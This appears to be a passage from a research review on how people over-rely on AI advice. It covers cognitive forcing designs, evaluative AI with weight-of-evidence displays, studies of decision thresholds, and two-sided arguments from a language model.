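People rated the designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also gave slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but these differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, mainly because people caught more of the AI's errors with designs they trusted and liked less. However, people gave their ratings afterwards, so noticing the errors may have reduced their trust.

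The researchers also measured how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Among people who scored high, the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Low scorers had relied on the AI less to begin with, but they made more mistakes of their own.

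When the AI was wrong, the designs helped high scorers find the right ingredient 21 points more often and low scorers 17 points more often. Only the high scorers made the best replacement significantly more often. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs may widen the gap between the two groups, but they tested each group separately and did not test whether one benefited more than the other. The high scorers also trusted and liked the designs less than immediate suggestions, while the low scorers rated the two about the same.

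Prompting people to think also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice immediately than when they had to answer first. Among those who answered first, overreliance rose slightly under time pressure. Requiring a first answer may therefore be least suitable for urgent decisions, and it can also make people defend a wrong first answer.

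Bo and colleagues tried a different way to make people think, giving them the AI's argument without the answer it supported. On the logic questions, this reduced overreliance, but people seemed to use correct advice less often. In the jar estimation task, people had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, and they became more likely to ignore advice that would have improved their estimate. The design mainly lowered reliance on advice, whether right or wrong, and people took much longer to process the advice.

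### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, who reviewed the psychology of explanation, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that AI systems should often help people test their own hypotheses instead of making a recommendation. He calls this approach evaluative AI. If a doctor is deciding between pneumonia and heart failure, the system would show what in the scan and the patient's history counts for and against each. The doctor would weigh this evidence and choose.

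The proposal removes the recommendation, so the user has nothing to confirm or disagree with, although the evidence can still be false or one-sided. A person who receives a recommendation has to decide whether to trust it as well as what the right answer is. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes this usual approach as "recommend and defend". Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when people must make a very large number of decisions, and that explanations of a model's output have other uses, such as regulation and scientific discovery.

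An early test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), used a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how likely an observation would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. If 80% of patients with a disease have a fever, compared with 20% of other patients, a fever is four times as likely with the disease and counts as evidence for it. The weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive for supporting evidence and negative for opposing evidence.

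People who saw such evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They were slightly more likely than people with recommendations to reject the AI when it was right, but in that experiment the benefit of relying on it less outweighed those mistakes. Even so, they may not have become better at telling good advice from bad, since greater doubt alone can improve accuracy if the AI is wrong often enough.

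*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a later test, found no gain in accuracy. The study showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some words were deliberately misleading. GPT-4 provided the help, and the researchers chose its outputs so that it was right 70% of the time. Groups given different kinds of help did not differ significantly in accuracy or in sensitivity (how well they could tell when a theme was really present). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

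The amount of evidence people needed before saying a theme was present did change. Negative numbers in the table mean they needed less evidence than people without AI.

| Help from the AI | Change in evidence threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
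| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller describe the lower thresholds as a hidden bias, citing the example of a forensic analyst who becomes too ready to identify a suspect. But people without AI were cautious in this task, so a lower threshold meant missing fewer real themes as well as reporting more false ones. Whether this is harmful depends on which error is worse. A lower threshold would be a serious problem in a criminal investigation but could be desirable when a doctor is screening for a treatable disease.

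The table also compares each group with people who had no AI, not with the other groups. A rough calculation from the reported margins of error suggests that evidence without a recommendation clearly differed from a recommendation with an explanation, but its difference from a recommendation alone could be due to chance. The claim that experts are just as susceptible has even less support. People who knew more about the task didn't have different thresholds on average, but this doesn't show that recommendations shifted their thresholds as much as other people's.

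Newer work on the proposal is mostly theoretical. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests building such systems on computational argumentation, a set of formal methods for deciding which claims to accept when arguments support and attack one another. Different models could then supply competing evidence about the same hypothesis. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test whether people would catch more errors.

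### Giving a rival answer its own argument

A system can also argue for another answer alongside the one it recommends. Recchia and colleagues tested this in the same experiment as the bonus. Each participant answered four two-option questions, then questioned the language model and answered again. When the researchers had asked the model the same questions beforehand, it answered three of the four correctly. They told participants that it was usually but not always right. A randomly chosen half also read the model's arguments for both options before they began questioning it.

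People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's own answer. With the average shift in this group, someone who first gave that answer a 50% chance would have raised it to about 74%, compared with 83% in the other group. But reading both arguments didn't significantly change how well people told right answers from wrong ones, as measured by how much further they moved towards the right ones.

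An unplanned analysis was more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth on average, so the arguments may have left some people very unsure or confident in the wrong answer.

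Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people found contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Questioning a model can therefore expose errors that a single explanation would not, but people still failed to correct most of them.

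Two-sided arguments also seemed to reduce overreliance in the earlier experiments on ChatGPT's fact-checks and on entrance-exam questions, but neither experiment established that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The contrastive explanations that helped people learn about exercise did not argue for both answers. They mentioned a rival answer only to explain why the AI's choice was better, and they did not reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants felt more competent and more in control when the AI contrasted its choice with a mistake it had predicted than when it used their own first answer for the contrast. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

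Searching for outside evidence doesn't necessarily help people detect wrong answers either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. Some also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. With or without that guidance, people became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.
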